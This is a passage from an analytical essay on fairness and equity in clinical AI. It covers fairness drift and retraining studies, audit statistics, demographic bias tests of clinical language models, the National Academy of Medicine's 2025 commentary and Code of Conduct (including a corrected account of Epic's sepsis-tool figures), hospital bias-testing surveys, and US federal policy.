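The study also measured model performance, not patient health. No surgeon acted on these predictions, so the results can't show whether fairness drift changed anyone's care. The data include only people who had an operation, so a model could perform equally well for both races even if Black veterans waited longer for surgery or never got it.

Measuring fairness gaps is a much narrower test than the 2021 framework calls for. A fairness gap compares how well a model predicts for different groups, while racial justice concerns who gets care and what happens to them. The tool in the Obermeyer study predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients and still directed help away from sicker Black patients. Measuring fairness gaps is useful because it can reveal a problem that well-meaning developers would miss if they tested a model only once. It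 can't replace the framework's earlier step of asking whether the model predicts the right thing.

### Later research on updating

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, tested full retraining, which the VA study did not. They used data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict weeks with repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. They compared a model that never changed with models retrained on all past data, a random sample of past data or only the latest batch.

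Retraining on all past data reduced the average sensitivity gap for all four characteristics that Bilionis and colleagues studied. The gap by sex fell from 0.21 to 0.16, and the gap by the caregiver's education fell from 0.25 to 0.17. But the education gap in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, grew from 0.07 to 0.10. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on only the latest batch consistently worsened disparities. Their averages don't fully support this, because that method produced the smallest sensitivity gap by sex, 0.13. The study suggests that retraining can narrow gaps that remain after rescaling, but the sample was small and the models were not very accurate.

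Checking whether an update has improved fairness is also a statistical problem. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, start from the VA study's finding that updates can narrow gaps between groups, widen them or leave them unchanged. They show that an audit can get the size of a change wrong if it uses only the absolute gap, without accounting for which group does better. Chance differences in either direction then count as unfairness and can't cancel out.

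In one of their examples, the old model has no fairness gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 percentage points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, audits would show an average increase of only about 3 points, because chance makes the old model look unfair. Averaging over more periods makes the estimate steadier but does not remove the bias. Recording each gap with its plus or minus sign, as the VA study did, avoids this error.

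The choice of statistical method also affects an audit's conclusions. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits and analyzed the same data with two ways of calculating a confidence interval. Switching from one to the other raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376, but also the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Thirteen of the 43 wrong conclusions were that updating had reduced a disparity when it had not.

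Some hospitals are nevertheless starting to monitor fairness routinely. Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025), including Embí but not Matheny, describe Vanderbilt's system, VAMOS, in *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that the dashboard covers accuracy, fairness and drift, and that other health systems, including Mass General Brigham, are joining a network built around VAMOS. Automatic alarms for fairness drift are at an earlier stage. *KAISEN* (2026) applies a standard change-detection method to fairness gaps, but describes this as an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool.

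### Bias in clinical language models

The VA models estimate one risk at a time. Large language models can recommend tests and treatments for almost any patient, so researchers usually look for bias by changing a patient's described identity while keeping the medical facts the same.

A team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai did this on a large scale. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes the results. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income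 patients. All nine models showed this pattern.

The clinical details were identical, so this is strong evidence that the labels changed the advice. It doesn't show how often doctors would follow that advice. The bias could harm patients through unnecessary procedures or psychiatric assessments, as well as through less care for disadvantaged patients.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases. GPT-5's decisions varied with the patient's background at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o, and it seemed worse on several measures.

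Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked a narrower question and got a different result. They tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 56 pain cases. Some versions of the cases stated the patient's race and sex, and others implied them only through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main set of models showed a difference after correction for multiple testing. Pain ratings differed by less than one point on a 10-point scale, which was too small to matter.

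The results for opioid decisions were less certain. In a smaller experiment with four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. They also studied only race and sex, while the Mount Sinai team found effects of homelessness, income and LGBTQIA+ identity across many kinds of emergency care. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and a model that treats Black and white patients alike in pain care may still be biased elsewhere.

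Young and Matthews found much larger differences between models than between patients. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. A hospital that switches models or changes the settings could alter the advice for every patient, and an earlier fairness audit might no longer apply.

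## The 2025 policy commentary and the Code of Conduct

Repeated fairness testing takes staff, data and money, and a small rural hospital may have little of any of them. Two 2025 texts that Matheny worked on, a policy commentary and the Code of Conduct, treat this shortage as itself an equity problem and look to the federal government for much of the solution.

### Advice to a new administration

The National Academy of Medicine assembled experts in 2024 to advise the incoming US administration, as it had in 2016 and 2020. Matheny, Goldsack and colleagues wrote the recommendations on AI, *Artificial Intelligence In Health And Health Care*, which *Health Affairs* published online on January 22, 2025. VUMC News, Vanderbilt's news service, calls Matheny the lead author, so the commentary is better evidence of his views than the Code of Conduct.

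The 12 authors count fairness, equity and the mitigation of bias as parts of trustworthiness, whereas the 2019 report had presented trust mainly as a result of transparency. Under the newer definition, a biased tool is untrustworthy even if its developer has disclosed everything about it. Matheny and colleagues call a model fair if it performs equally well across demographic groups and other groups that matter for its use. They don't say which measure of performance should count, although the choice can change whether a model qualifies as fair.

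Their second concern is access. They repeat the 2019 report's warning that smaller hospitals may struggle to afford AI, but they offer more specific remedies:

- **Payment.** Medicare and Medicaid could expand payments that encourage equitable adoption. One existing model is the extra money that Medicare pays hospitals for some costly new technologies.
- **Local validation.** Hospitals should test a tool under the conditions in which they will use it, then keep monitoring it, with separate checks for bias in subgroups.
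- **Certification.** Government should support certificates for tools that the FDA does not regulate as medical devices, so users need less technical expertise.
- **Patient involvement.** Government should require or reward the inclusion of patients throughout a tool's development and use.
- **Safety reports.** Hospitals should define, collect and monitor AI-related safety events in a standard way, together with patient safety organizations.

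The commentary also connects equity with legal liability. If a biased algorithm moves a minority patient down a waiting list, the patient may be unable to establish whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor was at fault. The same uncertainty may discourage poorer hospitals from using AI. Matheny and colleagues suggest that professional bodies write template terms for licenses and insurance.

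### The sepsis tool

To show why hospitals should test tools themselves, Matheny and colleagues describe a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A health record vendor had distributed it nationally. According to the commentary, an evaluation at one hospital found that it detected 183 (7%) of "2,552 patients with sepsis not treated with antibiotics" promptly, and missed 1,709 patients (67%) whom clinical teams had identified.

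This wording suggests that 2,552 patients had gone without timely antibiotics and that the tool caught 7% of them. But in the original study, from the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 was the total number of hospital stays with sepsis, however quickly doctors treated it.

| Hospital stays with sepsis | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gave no warning | 1,709 | 67% |
| Tool gave a warning, antibiotics were timely | 660 | 26% |
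| Tool gave a warning, antibiotics were not timely | 183 | 7% |
| Total | 2,552 | 100% |

The tool's sensitivity was therefore 33%, not 7%. The 7% describes how often it might have added to what doctors were already doing. The phrase about clinical teams is also doubtful, because the researchers identified sepsis by applying set criteria to the records. The 2,552 are hospitalizations, according to a summary by the NHLBI, the federal institute for heart, lung and blood research, and one patient can have several. Matheny and colleagues cite a later article on AI and patient safety instead of the study itself, which may explain the error.

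The corrected figures are still poor. The tool raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. These figures are a good argument for local validation, but they don't show bias, because they don't compare groups of patients. The commentary relies on the Obermeyer study for evidence of bias.

Matheny and colleagues do not name the vendor, which was Epic, the largest supplier of electronic records to US hospitals. Epic released a second version of the tool in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version did better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

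Local testing remained necessary even though each health system had tuned the new version to its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 on the tool's 100-point scale and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or overwhelm its staff with false alarms. Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

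### Which hospitals can check their tools

Paige Nong, who also worked with Platt to survey patients about trust, led a study of how hospitals evaluate predictive models, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. The study used a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias.

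Hospitals were more likely to test models if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems or had built their own models. Rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to use models at all. Nong warned that hospitals with few resources buy tools "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. These results support the commentary's argument that poorer hospitals have both less access to tools and less ability to check them.

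*Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* explains that the 44% covers only hospitals that tested most or all of their tools for bias, so it doesn't mean that most hospitals ignored bias. A federal analysis by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, also includes hospitals that tested fewer.

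| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of hospitals using predictive AI** | | |
| All hospitals | 66% | 71% |
| Hospitals in a larger system | 81% | 86% |
| Independent hospitals | 31% | 37% |
| **Bias testing among hospitals using it** | | |
| Tested all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or few models | 29% | 17% |

Testing became more thorough within a year, but the gap in use between independent hospitals and those in systems hardly changed. The survey relies on what hospital staff report and doesn't show how hospitals tested for bias or whether they corrected any they found. In 2024, 21% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital tested for bias.

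Generative AI, which produces text such as visit notes, complicates the argument that poor hospitals lack access. Richwine, Everson and Nong found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. After adjusting for other differences, they found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI. The gap for generative AI was smaller and could have been due to chance. Hospitals in the most deprived areas were about 6 points less likely to use either kind.

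Easier access to AI does not lead hospitals to evaluate it better. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) reported in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that hospitals with weaker evaluation of predictive AI were more likely to adopt generative AI early. According to Richwine and colleagues, generative AI has also spread faster than electronic records did under large federal subsidies. Payments for using AI may therefore do little for equity unless they also cover testing.

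Administrative tools need attention too. Chang and colleagues found that the share of predictive AI users applying it to billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, while the share applying it to scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. Nong's team found less local testing among hospitals that used models for billing than among those that used them to predict inpatients' risks, and suspected that hospitals wrongly regard administrative uses as safer. Matheny and colleagues write that some administrative tools may not need to be explainable, but only if hospitals validate them, check them for bias and keep monitoring them.

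### From draft to final Code

The Code began as a discussion draft, which Adams, Fontaine and colleagues published in April 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence in Health, Health Care, and Biomedical Science*. Matheny was not an editor or a steering committee member at the time, though five of his co-authors on the commentary were on the committee. He became an editor of the final version, which the Academy released in May 2025.

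The draft's editors compared 60 existing guidelines and research papers on responsible AI. Fairness and transparency were common themes, but inclusiveness was not. The editors noticed that few texts linked broad collaboration in design to less discriminatory results. They drew up ten principles, such as "Equitable" and "Transparent", and six shorter commitments to guide everyday decisions.

The equity wording hardly changed between the draft and the final Code. In both versions, the second commitment is to "ensure equitable distribution of benefit and risk for all." Its label changed from "Benefits" to "Ensure Equity", which made equity more visible without making the commitment more demanding. The "Equitable" principle, which calls for proof of appropriate steps toward fair development and access, is identical in the two versions. The editors made the safety and accountability principles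 slightly firmer by adding the word "controls" to each.

Most people who commented on the draft found it clear and relevant, but only about half thought it was enough to focus attention and action on the right issues, according to Adams and colleagues in the final Code. Working groups of developers, researchers, patients and others then wrote more detailed guidance.

The final commitments are to put human health and connection first, ensure equity, engage the people affected, improve the well-being of health workers, monitor performance, and innovate and learn. Matheny called the Code "essential guideposts for all stakeholders, from developers to clinicians to patients" in comments to Vanderbilt's news service, quoted in HealthExec's *Healthcare AI now*. He said the Academy wanted ethical frameworks and patients' needs and perspectives to remain central. He didn't mention bias or equity in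 the quoted remarks, and it is unclear whether he has commented on the Code since.

### What "Ensure Equity" involves

Adams and colleagues propose two main actions under this commitment. The first is a standard set of measures for bias in data, in a tool's output and in its use, with public reports of the results. A hospital with a readmission model could apply them to women and men as follows:

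- **Data:** what share of the training records came from women, and were women's readmissions recorded as completely as men's?
- **Output:** are the model's sensitivity and calibration similar for both sexes?
- **Use:** do nurses call the women the model flags as often as the men?

The VA study of fairness drift measured only the models' output. Also measuring how staff use it would make an evaluation better reflect patients' actual care, since staff can treat people unequally even when the predictions are fair. But Adams and colleagues leave the choice of measures to researchers and federal agencies and don't say how large a gap is acceptable. Until someone decides both, two hospitals can report different measures and both appear fair.

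The second action is to support organizations and communities with few resources, on the model of the federal program that encouraged hospitals to adopt electronic records. But Apathy, Holmgren and Adler-Milstein found in 2021 that critical access hospitals had obtained electronic records but struggled to keep up with the more advanced functions. A similar program for AI could leave small hospitals with software they can't evaluate.

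Under the same commitment, Adams and colleagues want developers to use representative data and to apply fairness measures before and after release. They also want patients and equity experts to take part from the first design, because developers may have no training in ethics and usually can't speak for patients.

### What "Engage Impacted Individuals" involves

The third commitment treats patients as "partners with agency", which means they should be able to influence decisions as well as comment on them. Adams and colleagues want them involved from choosing a problem through to monitoring. With the tool in the Obermeyer study, for example, patients who had trouble getting care might have questioned the use of past spending as a measure of need.

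Each organization would also have a local governance body that included everyone with a stake in the tool and had open procedures for making decisions and handling conflicts. Conflicts are likely when the person using a tool isn't the person it affects, as when a clinic uses one to double-book appointments. The Code's principles would guide the body's decisions, but Adams and colleagues don't specify how many seats patients should have or whether they could block a tool.

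Many hospitals already have part of this structure. Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI had a dedicated committee or task force responsible for evaluating it. The survey results don't show whether patients belonged to these committees.

Finally, Adams and colleagues want patients to be able to find out what AI is, how it is used in their own care, and its risks and benefits. They compare this to ClinicalTrials.gov, the public register of medical studies, and want patients to help design the educational material. Besides disclosing that a doctor uses AI, a register could give patients the facts about performance and training data that raised trust in the experiments described earlier.

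### Objections and replies

The Code is voluntary, so a developer can ignore it without penalty. Adams and colleagues accept this and say they do not expect the whole industry to adopt it. They describe it as a "touchstone" against which organizations can check their own rules. Their answer on enforcement is a cycle that they call Tight-Loose-Tight, explained in the Adams and colleagues summary of the Code:

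1. **Tight:** leaders agree on goals and policies.
2. **Loose:** hospitals and companies decide how to meet those goals locally.
3. **Tight:** shared measures, certification and public reports show how well they did.

Suppose health systems agree that readmission models should work equally well for Black and white patients. One hospital might retrain its model while another changes its threshold, but both would publish the same measures. If the results were poor, a hospital could lose its certificate or a developer could lose customers. This is a reasonable way to combine common standards with local freedom, but it depends on judging results by standard measures, which the Code of Conduct says still need to be created.

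Another objection is that some of the commentary's authors worked for companies that could gain from several of its recommendations. Three of the 12 worked for Epic, Google and Microsoft, and Epic also helped fund the work on the draft Code. These recommendations include payments for adopting AI and clearer liability rules that would make hospitals more willing to buy it.

That doesn't prove that the companies shaped the advice. Local validation and safety reports would expose their products to more scrutiny, and the sepsis example reflects poorly on an Epic product, though the company isn't named. The commentary includes a notice that its views are those of individuals, and the authors' disclosures are online. In the Code, Adams and colleagues tell developers to recognize conflicts between profit and the commitments, and to put the commitments first "while still meeting business needs."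 They offer no test for whether a developer has done so.

The equity commitment also depends heavily on the federal government. Adams and colleagues make researchers and federal agencies responsible for the standard bias measures, and federal agencies alone responsible for supporting poorer organizations. They also mention other sources of pressure. Insurers could tie payment to a tool's fairness, and clinicians who influence purchases could insist on contracts that require disclosure. Large health systems are better able to insist on such contracts than a small hospital with one main software supplier.

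### Adoption and federal policy since 2025

It is hard to tell who has adopted the Code, because an organization that uses it to check its own rules doesn't have to say so. A reliable count would require the certification that Adams and colleagues propose. The Code has attracted some professional interest. In *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, for example, Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026) discuss how to integrate nurses' perspectives into it, but such interest is not evidence that hospitals have changed their practice.

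Two days before the commentary appeared, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI. Two rules that the Department of Health and Human Services had issued in 2024 still took effect for clinical algorithms in 2025. From January, the HTI-1 rule required vendors of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supplied, including their training data, validation and fairness. From May, a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required health care organizations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by decision support tools.

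In December 2025 the department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the information requirements for predictive tools as part of a wider reduction in regulation. Nong's team had recommended that developers supply more information, because the hospitals that buy their models depend on it most and often lack the staff to test the models themselves.

Federal agencies still did some work on the subject. The department's health technology office published Chang and colleagues' figures on bias testing in September 2025. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the Rural Health Transformation Program, which the Medicare and Medicaid agency runs, could help small hospitals build the capacity to use AI. Money from that program could provide part of the support the Code calls for, but only if hospitals use some of it to evaluate the tools they buy.
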